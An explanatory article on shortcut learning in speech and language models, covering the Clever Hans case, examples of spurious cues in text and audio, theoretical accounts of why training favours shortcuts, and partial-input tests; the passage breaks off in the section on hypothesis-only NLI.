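# Shortcut learning in speech and language models: how spurious correlations pass for competence and how they are detected

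## What a shortcut is and why an ordinary test score can hide it

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in *Clever Hans* that the horse was reacting to his questioners. Those who knew the answer involuntarily jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped. He got 90 to 100% of the answers right when the questioner knew the answer, and at most 10% when the questioner did not. In tests with large blinders, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 where he could see the questioner and in two of the 35 where he could not.

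Shortcut learning is the machine learning counterpart of what Hans did, and many researchers call it the Clever Hans effect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the usual definition of a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. A decision rule is the mapping from inputs to answers that the trained model carries out. A shortcut relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the data, as the head movement did for Hans. The core feature is the evidence that the task is about, which stays valid across datasets.

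In a toy example of how this happens, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use location and ignore shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A learner can't work out from the pictures alone which rule people intended. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken the location shortcut, so the shortcut depended on the model's design as well as the data.

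### The models and how researchers test them

Most current speech and language models are transformers. A transformer takes a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each piece of text or slice of sound, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector with a weighted mix of the others, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. As a result, the vector for "bank" is different when the word appears beside "river" than when it appears beside "loan".

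Training usually has two stages. Pretraining sets the network's parameters using a large amount of unlabelled data. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word or a missing one. Fine-tuning then continues training on data for one task, such as natural language inference (NLI), which is deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Large language models often perform a task without being fine-tuned for it, using instructions or a few worked examples in the prompt instead.

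A benchmark is a shared set of test examples with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Its makers commonly gather one pool of examples and split it at random into training and test sets. This makes the test in-distribution, meaning that its examples come from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from another source or with different statistical regularities.

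Speech models need an extra step to get from sound to vectors. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) describe a system in which a stack of convolutional layers turns the waveform into one vector about every 20 milliseconds, and a transformer adds context from the rest of the recording. For pretraining, they masked about half of the vectors, in stretches that averaged 300 milliseconds. The network had to identify the true content of each masked slice among 100 wrong candidates from the same recording. For speech recognition, they added a new output layer and fine-tuned the model on transcribed speech.

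Other uses freeze the large pretrained network. *SUPERB* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of ten speech tasks, takes a weighted sum of the vectors from the frozen network's layers. For tasks that need one label per recording, this sum is averaged over time and goes to a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight for each class and picks the class with the highest total. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024) keeps this setup, in which only the layer weights and the small task model are trained.

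Using the output of the smaller version of wav2vec 2.0, the SUPERB classifiers reached 96% accuracy in spotting keywords, 75% in identifying speakers and 63% in telling four emotions apart. The same frozen network therefore supplies information about the words, the voice and the mood, and a classifier for one of them can use the others. The classifiers average the network's output over the whole recording, including the silences, so background sound between the words can also reach them.

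### Neighbouring problems

People often use "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" interchangeably. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes a distinction: a spurious correlation in the data becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. The correlation may come from careless data collection, as when every photograph of a waterbird carries a photographer's signature and no photograph of a landbird does. It may also exist outside the dataset, because waterbirds spend their time near water. Either way, the correlation is spurious if the task is to identify the bird itself.

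In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers trained sound classifiers on data that paired a target sound with an accompanying one. Removing the accompanying sound significantly reduced accuracy for four of the pairs, including car and male speech. The researchers found no sign of a shortcut for dog and clock, although the training data contained the same kind of pairing. A correlation in a dataset is therefore a warning that models trained on it may have learned a shortcut, but the models still have to be tested.

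Definitions differ on how strong the correlation may be. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) requires that a spurious cue appear with more than one label. *Navigating Shortcuts* also includes cues that always appear with the same label. The broader definition seems more useful because it covers the worst case for a tester, in which the dataset contains no example that could reveal the shortcut.

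Shortcut learning differs from both ordinary error and overfitting. A model that has learned the core feature imperfectly will miss slurred words and ambiguous sentences, but its mistakes will not correlate with an incidental cue. An overfit model has learned a rule that fits the training examples but fails on fresh ones from the same source, so any in-distribution test exposes it.

Memorising test answers is a different problem from learning a shortcut. If the pretraining text contained the test questions and their solutions, a model can reproduce the stored answers, but its score falls on new questions of the same kind. A shortcut still works on those new questions because they contain the same cue. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the two less sharply. In one of their analogies, a pupil who learns a chapter by rote and does well in a multiple-choice exam is a case of shortcut learning.

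A drop in score on new data suggests a shortcut when it follows a change in one incidental cue while the core feature stays intact. Other drops have different causes. Heavy traffic noise, for example, damages the speech itself and would lower the score of any model, including one that relies only on the core feature.

The same cue can be legitimate in one task and a shortcut in another. If the task were to classify photographs by habitat, the water would be the core feature and the bird a distraction. Speaker identification depends on the traits that distinguish one speaker's voice from another, but those traits are a nuisance in emotion recognition.

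Even within one task, it can be hard to tell whether a feature is a shortcut. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, studied classifiers for dysarthria, a motor disorder of speech, on the TORGO dataset, which has seven affected speakers and eight controls. Loudness features influenced the predictions most. They note that dysarthria affects a speaker's volume, but recording gain and distance to the microphone also change the measured loudness, and they suspect that the recordings explain the result. After they brought the recordings to a common level, the classifier still reached an F1-score of 0.83 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), now relying mainly on features of vowel resonance and spectral shape. The classifier evidently didn't need differences in recording level, but it remains unclear whether the loudness it had used before was a symptom or an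 artefact.

### One score, two models

Take a named shortcut and sort the test examples by what it would answer. On aligned examples the shortcut gives the right answer, and on conflicting examples it gives the wrong one. If r is the share of aligned examples, then

accuracy = r × (accuracy on aligned examples) + (1 − r) × (accuracy on conflicting examples).

This is the formula for a weighted average, so it holds exactly. As an invented example, suppose one model follows only the cue and scores 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones. Another model uses the core feature imperfectly and scores 90% on both.

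| Share of aligned examples, r | Model that follows the cue | Model that uses the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% |

On a test with r = 0.9, nobody can tell the two apart. A random split produces this situation because it gives the test set about the same r as the training set, so the cue works as well in testing as it did in training. Adding more test examples from the same pool doesn't help, because it only measures the same 90% more precisely.

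A score of 90% at r = 0.9 is compatible with any accuracy on the conflicting examples, from 0% (if accuracy on the aligned examples is 100%) to 100% (if it is about 89%). Only a score above r implies a minimum. Since accuracy on the aligned examples cannot exceed 100%, accuracy on the conflicting examples must be at least (score − r) / (1 − r). For example, a score of 95% at r = 0.9 requires at least 50% accuracy on the conflicting examples.

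If the two group accuracies stay fixed, the formula also implies that changing the mix moves the score by the change in r times the gap between the accuracies. Going from r = 0.9 to r = 0.5 lowers the cue-following model's score by 0.4 × 100 = 40 points and leaves the other model's score unchanged. In real data the group accuracies may not stay fixed, because a new dataset usually differs in more than the mix. Conflicting examples may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the cue, so a gap alone does not quite prove that a model relies on the cue.

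Many studies therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, which is usually the conflicting examples. In the invented case it is 0% for one model and 90% for the other. But researchers have to think of the cue first, because both r and the groups are defined by it.

Real models tend to fall between these extremes. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model OLMo-2 on short factual statements in which each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter version completed 94% of the statements correctly when facts appeared in their usual pattern, but 40% when they appeared in the pattern of a different kind of fact. A test in which 90% of the statements used their usual pattern would have produced a respectable score of 89%.

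Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from comparative psychology, that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut adequately explains the result. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model has the ability, but it does not show that a given model took a shortcut. A score of 90% at r = 0.9 is equally compatible with the sound model.

### The cues that models exploit

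In text, the cues are in the words, their arrangement and the writing style. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys studies of language models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Some of the preferences it describes come from training, such as a tendency to choose answer options in a particular position. Others come from the prompt, where the few examples can act as a biased dataset. If every example that mentions a city is labelled "negative", the model may also label the next sentence that mentions a city "negative".

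Audio contains cues from the recording as well as from the spoken words. Several such cues have been found in work on spoofing detectors, models that decide whether a recording is real human speech or synthetic speech. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) reports that in ASVspoof 2019, a widely used dataset for such detectors, the length of the silence before and after the speech was a strong clue to whether a recording was real. Strong detectors performed worse without that silence. Silence can also be a cue in medical recordings, and *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) traces this cue to the recording environment.

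Loudness and noise can also mislead a detector. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) reports that detectors became more likely to flag real speech as fake when recordings were processed to make loud passages quieter and quiet passages and background noise louder. *SpurAudio* (2026) covers background sound in few-shot classification, where a model has to learn a new class of sound from a handful of recordings.

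| Medium | Cue | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Word identity | The word "not" lets the language model BERT pick the right line of argument more often than chance | Found in a model; Geirhos and colleagues |
| Text | Word overlap | In NLI, a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words gets the label "implied" | Found in models; Song and colleagues |
| Text | Length | The longest answer option is usually the correct one | Invented example |
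| Text | Position | Models favour the options at the start or end of a list | Found in models; Song and colleagues |
| Text | Style | Accuracy shifts when plain English becomes Shakespearean English | Found in models; Song and colleagues |
| Text | Sentence pattern | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" still gets the answer "France" | Found in a model; Shaib and colleagues |
| Audio | Silence | Silence at the ends of a recording separates real from synthetic speech | Found in the data, and detectors got worse without it; *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* |
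| Audio | Background noise | A few-shot classifier matches recordings by their background | Found in models; *SpurAudio* |
| Audio | Microphone | Silent stretches reveal at which site, and so with which equipment, someone recorded a speaker | Site found in the data, equipment a likely part of it; Jouaiti and Ma |
| Audio | Loudness | Real speech with its loud and quiet parts evened out counts as fake | Found in models; *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* |
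| Audio | Speaker | A patient appears in both training and test data, and the classifier matches the voice to the diagnosis | A known risk, which Jouaiti and Ma avoid by splitting the data by speaker |
| Audio | Words spoken | Actors read angry sentences in an angry voice, and the classifier goes by the sentences | Invented example |

The evidence for these entries varies in strength. The recording-site result comes from a dataset of people who stutter, where a classifier distinguished the sites from silence alone with an F1-score of up to 0.89. This proves that the cue is available, but not that any diagnostic model uses it. The "Paris" question is weak evidence on its own, because a model might link Paris with France whatever the sentence. The drop from 94% to 40% ties the behaviour to the sentence pattern.

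### Kinds of evidence

Researchers use several methods to find out whether a model relies on a shortcut, and each helps them answer a different question. Theorists work out when training leads to a shortcut even though the core feature was available to learn.

A partial-input test withholds the part of the input that the task needs, such as the premise in NLI or all the speech in a recording, to see whether the label is still predictable. Pfungst used blinders in a similar way to test whether the horse Hans could answer without seeing the questioner. Such a test is reliable only if the withheld part is fully removed. In an earlier series, Pfungst had only small blinders, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could be sure whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans got 72% of those right. Counting them as "not seen" would have put his success rate without sight at about half, and Pfungst remarks that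 several observers made this mistake.

Controlled test sets contain examples on which a specific shortcut and the core feature predict different answers, so the model's answers show which one it follows. Pfungst did something similar when he deliberately gave the head signal and could make the horse respond at will. In training experiments, researchers add a cue to the training data or remove it, then retrain the model to test whether the correlation in the data caused the behaviour.

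Researchers inspect the model itself to learn which parts of the input or the network produced an answer, as Jouaiti and Ma did when they ranked the features behind the dysarthria predictions. Results on new datasets, new speakers and systems in use show how much of a model's benchmark performance carries over to other settings. These results are the hardest to interpret, because the patients, rooms and microphones all change at once when a model is tested at a new hospital.

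## Theory: why training favours shortcuts

Theorists have studied both the data that make a shortcut possible and the training that leads a model to use it. The work on data is mostly a dispute over which correlations count as "spurious". Why training favours the shortcut is harder to explain, because the core feature usually predicts the label better than the spurious cue does, and one would expect a learner that minimises its errors to use the core feature.

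### Which correlations are spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no single word should predict the label in a language understanding task, so every correlation between a word and a label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if knowing any single feature of the input, such as the presence of one word, leaves all labels equally likely. For example, most film reviews that contain "amazing" are positive, but a competent reader judges the whole sentence and understands that "I found it amazing that anyone stayed to the end" is negative.

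In real datasets, some words appear more often with one label than another, and a simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a collector draws examples from a perfectly balanced source but discards each negative example containing "amazing" with probability q and draws another. Among the remaining examples with "amazing", the share of positive ones is 1 / (2 − q), which is 50% when q is 0 and about 56% when q is 0.2. Gardner and colleagues claim only that annotators' habits and the wording of their instructions have roughly this effect on the data, not that annotators actually work this way.

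To find such words, they compute

z = (observed label share − expected share) / √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the expected share and n is the number of times the word occurs. For a word seen 1,000 times with 560 positive labels, and p = 0.5, the numerator is 0.06 and the denominator about 0.0158, so z ≈ 3.8. An unbiased source would produce a value that high about 7 times in 100,000. This would be strong evidence for one word picked in advance. But a dataset has thousands of words, and among 28,000 of them about two would get there by luck. Gardner and colleagues corrected for this when they tested the 28,000 words of SNLI, a large NLI dataset. Their correction requires a z of about 5, which the word in the example would reach only after some 1,700 occurrences at the same 56%.

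Because z grows with the square root of n, collecting more data in the same way turns up more of these words, even though no correlation gets stronger. A random sample of 24% of SNLI had far fewer of them than the full set. A very common word can also have a high z when it is only slightly correlated with a label. The two words with the highest z for the label "neutral" were "for" and "to".

Even slight correlations between a word and a label seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave fine-tuned transformers single-word inputs and compared the 50 words with the highest z for a label with the 50 lowest. ALBERT, fine-tuned on SNLI, gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for "implied", 12.5 for "contradiction" and 7.9 for "neutral". For RoBERTa, fine-tuned on a dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2.2 points for "implied".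 Real NLI examples are longer than one word, however, and the correlation may matter less when the model has a whole sentence to use.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a toy grammar to show that a word's correlation with the label is a poor guide to whether the word affects it. His sentences have three parts: a food, a linking phrase and an adjective, as in "the pizza turned out to be delicious". Suppose reviewers like pizza, so 70% of the pizza sentences are positive. "Pizza" then predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment of any given sentence, so the label is counterfactually invariant to the food. The term comes from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), which uses it for the requirement that changing an irrelevant part of the input should not change a model's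 prediction.

A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. If half of the positive sentences contain "is delicious" and half "isn't disappointing", while the negative ones are split equally between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious", every word appears equally often with both labels. The data then meet Gardner and colleagues' criterion, yet changing either the verb or the adjective flips the sentiment. Such balance is very unlikely in practice, because people who enjoyed a meal rarely write that it wasn't disappointing. Almost every word in a real dataset will therefore have some correlation with the label. Eisenstein concludes that only knowledge of the task can distinguish harmful correlations from the rest.

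Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make that separation with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the cue. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, while negation in NLI can be necessary without being sufficient. If the premise is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", then "The differential will not grow" contradicts it, and a reader needs the "not" to tell. But many sentences contain a "not" and contradict nothing. Word overlap between premise and hypothesis is similar. Replacing a shared word with anything but a synonym usually destroys the implication, but two sentences can share all their words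 and still mean different things.

A good model ignores the director's name, so a tester can check for that shortcut by swapping names. Negation needs a different test because a good model does use it, and only a rule that goes straight from "not" to "contradiction" is a shortcut. To expose that rule, a tester has to keep the "not" and change other words until the label changes, but the model may find those other words difficult for unrelated reasons. Joshi and colleagues found that this can badly distort a result. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI, another large NLI dataset, and tested it on pairs of sentences that share many words but where the first does not imply the second. It got 94% of such pairs from MNLI right, but only 56% of pairs from a controlled test set whose sentence constructions are rare in MNLI.

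Gardner and colleagues' criterion seems more useful as a standard for tests than as a definition of "spurious". On a test that meets it, no one-word rule can beat chance, so a high score has to come from combinations of words. As a definition, it classes both "Spielberg" and "not" as spurious, and a model that ignored both words could not do NLI.

### How training passes over a perfect feature

If a cue carries information that the core feature lacks, a model that minimises its errors should use both. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, study the case where the cue adds no information. The core feature completely determines the label, as a bird's body determines its species, so a model could reach zero error without the cue. They attribute the shortcut to how standard training selects among the many rules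 that fit the training data.

In their example, the label y is +1 or −1, and the input is a list of 300 numbers. The first number is the shortcut. It is +10 or −10, and its sign matches y in 90% of the training examples. The second number is the core feature, a perfect one because it always equals y. The other 298 are random noise. The linear model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and answers with the sign of the total. The margin is this total times y. It is positive when the answer is right, and a larger positive margin means a more confident answer.

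The usual loss in classification is cross-entropy, which for one example is log(1 + e^(−margin)). It falls as the margin rises but never reaches zero. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, therefore keeps enlarging them even after every training answer is right, and only the proportions between them settle. Earlier mathematical work had shown that, when a linear rule can separate the classes, these proportions approach those of the maximum-margin solution, the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

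This solution can be worked out like a bill, with the sum of squared weights as the price:

- The core feature alone needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1. The price is 1.
- The shortcut is ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 gives the aligned examples the same margin. The price is 0.01, but the conflicting examples end up with a margin of −1.
- The noise can rescue the conflicting examples. Each example has its own random pattern of 298 numbers, and adding a small multiple of that pattern to the weights (with the sign of the example's label) raises its margin a lot. The gain grows in proportion to the number of noise dimensions, whereas the disturbance to any other example grows only with the square root of that number.

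In an invented case with a single conflicting example, using the shortcut and the noise together incurs a weight penalty of less than 0.05, compared with 1 for the core feature. Each further conflicting example increases the penalty, so the argument works only while there are few of them. Puli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when fewer than a tenth of the training examples conflict, the dimensions sufficiently outnumber the conflicting examples, and the shortcut's scale is large enough. The memorised noise patterns do not help on new examples, and accuracy on new conflicting examples is then no better than chance.

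The simulation used 1,000 training examples and reversed the shortcut in the test data, so that it agreed with the label in only 10% of cases. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but stayed under 40% on the test, even after 50,000 passes through the data. It got about 90% of test examples right when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% when it didn't, for an overall accuracy of about 36% (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30%). The final training loss was around one billionth, so the optimisation had not stalled at a poor fit to the training data. Many earlier explanations of shortcut learning rely on the model having more weights than training examples, which this one did not.

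Standard training allows margins to differ as long as the smallest is large enough. The remedy is to train for equal margins. A rule that uses only the core feature gives every example the same margin, whereas relying on the shortcut raises the margins of aligned examples and lowers those of conflicting ones. In the linear example with fewer weights than training examples, Puli and colleagues prove that any rule with equal margins uses only the core feature. They used this idea to design four loss functions, which they call margin control. Some of these losses rise again once a margin passes a threshold, and others add a penalty for large outputs.

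| Task | Cue | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | Worst-group accuracy, four margin-control losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird in an image | Land or water in the background | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CelebA: hair colour in an image | Gender | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| CivilComments: toxicity of an online comment | Mention of a demographic group | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

These results are averages of two runs, with settings chosen on examples whose subgroup was known. When the settings were chosen without subgroup information, the gain on CivilComments shrank to between 5 and 7 points. The theory behind the remedy doesn't strictly cover these experiments, because the networks had more parameters than training examples, so many different rules could produce equal margins. One of the four losses also came originally from a different theory of shortcut learning, so its success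 isn't evidence for one theory over the other. The maximum-margin account also predicts that giving the conflicting examples more weight in the loss leads to the same solution, while discarding aligned examples can lead to a different one.

### Availability against predictivity

The model in this example relied on the shortcut because the shortcut was ten times larger than the core feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) treat scale as one form of availability, which is how easily a model can extract a feature from the input. They separate availability from predictivity, which is how often the feature alone gives the right label. To vary the two independently, they generated data from two hidden numbers, a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right no more often. They then multiplied the shortcut by a larger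 factor or passed the core feature through layers of random transformations.

When neither the shortcut nor the intended feature predicts the label perfectly, even the best possible classifier uses both. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best classifier. Neural networks favoured the more available feature when both were equally predictive, and even when it was less predictive if the gap in availability was large enough. The bias increased with the number of layers and was larger in networks with a nonlinear step between layers than in purely linear ones.

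They back this up with a theorem about very wide two-layer networks. Let a be the scale of a feature and μ its strength, which increases with predictivity. A network with ReLU, a common nonlinear step that replaces negative values with zero, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ. Their formula gives μ = 1.28 for a predictivity of 90% and μ = 1.04 for 85%. A shortcut that is right 85% of the time would then win once its scale is about 1.24 times that of the core feature. This figure is rough, because the proof rests on several approximations and the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative. The theorem is therefore much better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. In one series of experiments the scale ratio was 64.

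The same thing happened with images. In artificial pictures of a circle and a square, each with a colour that carried a feature, the image network ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape even when it was less predictive. On Waterbirds, making the background more predictive lowered accuracy on pictures where the bird and background conflicted, far more than it would have for the best possible classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour reduced the drop.

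Hermann and colleagues found almost no shortcut bias in linear models, and their theorem shows none in linear networks, whereas Puli and colleagues prove that linear models have a strong one. The difference is probably due to noise in the inputs. Hermann and colleagues built their inputs from the two features alone, so a linear model had no noise it could use to memorise the exceptions. Their core feature also did not predict the label perfectly, so the classes overlapped and training could not keep enlarging the margins indefinitely. Recordings and sentences are full of incidental detail that can identify individual examples, and in this respect Puli and colleagues' setting seems closer to real data.

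### Why the simple feature comes first

Many researchers explain shortcuts by simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to settle on simple functions when more complicated ones would also fit. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved a version of it for two-layer networks that start from very small weights. Early in training, the units that influence the output line up along a few directions. These directions depend on the data, not on the number of units, so a wide network at first behaves like a small one. On data with a nonlinear pattern called XOR, the bias becomes stronger as the loss approaches zero, though this result rests on an assumption that they checked only by experiment. The increase in bias suggests that features from the middle of training may carry over better to new data, and their experiments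 with images supported this.

Puli and colleagues object that an early preference for simple features doesn't explain why the network fails to learn the better feature later. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, offer a mechanism for one case. In their data, the label is the exclusive or (XOR) of two binary inputs, meaning it is positive when they differ. Neither input predicts the label alone, so the network has to learn the combination. Eisenstein's balanced grammar has the same structure, with negation and the adjective as the two inputs. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a share λ of the examples, and the remaining inputs are noise.

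LaBonte and Muthukumar follow a two-layer ReLU network through training on fresh batches of examples. The weight on the shortcut starts to grow exponentially almost at once, because using the third input immediately reduces the loss. The weights for the XOR combination grow at a similar rate, but their initial push is weaker by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of inputs. Soon the shortcut gives all the aligned examples a large margin, so they contribute little to the cross-entropy gradient. Since aligned examples are nearly all of the data, little gradient is left for learning XOR. As d grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones. By then it has seen about as many examples as it would have needed to learn XOR without the shortcut.

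The proof holds only if the share of conflicting examples, λ, shrinks towards zero as d increases. If λ stays constant, the shortcut's margin stops growing at around log((1 − λ)/λ), where the pull of the aligned examples balances that of the conflicting ones. The conflicting examples keep producing a high loss, which the network can reduce only by learning XOR. In an idealised calculation for a single unit, the XOR signal grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is 0.40 when 10% of the examples conflict and 0.09 when 1% do, so learning is more than four times slower in the second case. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, the network eventually learned XOR and classified both groups correctly. It used separate units for the signal and the shortcut, and never fully lost the shortcut.

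Batch size may also affect whether a network learns the shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, model the training examples as players that compete to strengthen different parts of the network. In their analysis, gradient descent on the whole dataset at once favours the shortcut, while descent on small random batches favours the core feature. They assume that the network has already formed separate subnetworks for the two features, which LaBonte and Muthukumar's network fails to do when exceptions are rare. The two results are compatible, because LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof requires large batches and their simulations used 5,000 examples per batch. In Li and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits, the network learned colour first and the digit later, and smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour.

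### A price in bits

None of these accounts makes it easy to predict how much data a model needs before it drops a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, do make such predictions, by treating learning as a problem of compression. Imagine sending the labels of N examples to somebody who already has the inputs. One way is to send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever corrections the rule needs. Leaving out the bits that no rule could save, the message costs

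cost = bits for the rule + N × excess bits per example.

The excess is the average extra message length per label when the rule is used instead of the best possible prediction. Marty and colleagues hypothesise that a neural network ends up with the rule that makes the whole message shortest. A simple rule adds only a small fixed length to the message, but its mistakes add more with every new example.

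In an invented example, a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.30 bits per example, while a robust rule based on the core feature takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.05. For N examples, the totals are equal when 100 + 0.30N = 1,100 + 0.05N, which gives N = 4,000. The shortcut has the smaller total below 4,000 examples, and the robust rule does above that. A shortcut with fewer exceptions wastes fewer bits per example, so it takes more examples before the robust rule has the smaller total. If the cue always agrees with the label, the shortcut wastes nothing, and no amount of data from the same source will give the robust rule the smaller total.

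More data can also lead away from the robust rule. Data often come from several environments, such as different hospitals, each with its own incidental correlations. A more elaborate rule could first work out from the background noise which hospital made a recording, and then use whatever cues happen to work there. On the training mix this can be the best predictor of all, with no excess bits, but it fails at a new hospital. If it takes 5,100 bits to describe, it overtakes the robust rule at N = 80,000:

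| Training examples, N | Shortcut | Robust rule | Environment-dependent rule | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,150 | 5,100 | Shortcut |
| 4,000 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 5,100 | Shortcut and robust rule tie |
| 20,000 | 6,100 | 2,100 | 5,100 | Robust rule |
| 80,000 | 24,100 | 5,100 | 5,100 | Robust and environment-dependent rules tie |
| 200,000 | 60,100 | 11,100 | 5,100 | Environment-dependent rule |

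Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. The simple shortcut was the digit's colour, and the complicated cue was a small watermark drawn from a set of patterns that differed between environments. They varied how reliable the features were and how many watermarks a network would have to memorise. The predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with those of trained networks, although the trained networks switched gradually rather than at a single point, as the theory predicts.

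The agreement is impressive, but the theory depends on measuring how fast the network learns each feature separately. Marty and colleagues measured the bits for a rule by training a network on data in which only one feature was informative and adding up its extra losses before it had learned the feature. A "simple" rule is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The theory uses these measurements to predict which feature the network will rely on when several are informative, but it doesn't explain why the network learns colour faster than shape. Explaining that requires availability and the growth rates in the XOR model.

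### From small models to transformers

The arguments about correlations in the data apply to any model trained on that data, but the results about training come from much simpler systems than current speech and language models.

| Account | What the mathematics covers | What the experiments used |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin (Puli and colleagues) | Linear models | Generated data, two image tasks, one text task |
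| Availability (Hermann and colleagues) | Very wide two-layer networks, with approximations | Generated data and images |
| XOR (LaBonte and Muthukumar) | Two-layer networks, when conflicting examples are vanishingly rare | Simulations of the same networks |
| Description length (Marty and colleagues) | An ideal compressor | Images of digits |

The maximum-margin argument probably best fits a small classifier trained on top of a frozen network, as in the SUPERB speech benchmark, because the trained part is close to a linear model. If the speaker's voice or the background noise has a larger scale in the frozen network's output than the evidence for the task, and exceptions to the shortcut are few, the argument applies almost unchanged. Whether real speech vectors meet these conditions has to be measured.

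Fine-tuning a whole transformer is further from the setting of the theory. It often meets some of the theory's conditions, namely cross-entropy loss, a modest dataset and training until few errors remain. But it starts from pretrained weights, whereas the proofs for two-layer networks start from small random ones. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of the robust rule, so that a model can learn it from less data. They did not test this, and pretraining could just as well shorten the description of a shortcut. For example, a network that already represents speaker identity has little more to learn to match voices to diagnoses.

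The maximum-margin argument fits the pretraining of language models poorly. The preceding text seldom determines the next word, so no core feature predicts it perfectly, and the loss cannot approach zero. The XOR analysis is closer in one respect, since its network trains on fresh examples throughout, but its labels also have no randomness. When a language model picks up a cue from a few examples in its prompt, its weights do not change, so none of these accounts applies directly.

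For large models, the theory is best used as a source of predictions. OLMo-2's trouble with unfamiliar sentence patterns fits all four accounts, so it doesn't favour any of them. A more informative experiment would vary the amount of fine-tuning data or the share of conflicting examples, and check whether the model changes its rule where the theory predicts.

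## Tests with part of the input removed

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the usual procedure for a partial-input test. Researchers remove all but one part of the input from every training and test example, then train a new model from scratch and test it. If the task requires the missing part, the new model should do no better than chance. A higher score means that the remaining part is enough to predict the label in at least some examples.

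The chance level depends on the data. Random guessing on four-option questions scores 25% on average. When some labels are more common than others, researchers usually compare a model's score with the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label.

Some versions of the test skip the training step. Researchers can instead prompt an existing large language model with part of the question left out. A low score is then harder to interpret, because the model may handle incomplete questions poorly even when the remaining text contains a usable cue. A model trained on the reduced examples has had the chance to learn that cue.

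### Natural language inference from the hypothesis alone

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the NLI datasets SNLI and MNLI. Each worker read a premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. In 2018, two groups of researchers showed that it was often possible to tell from the hypothesis alone which of the three a worker was trying to write.

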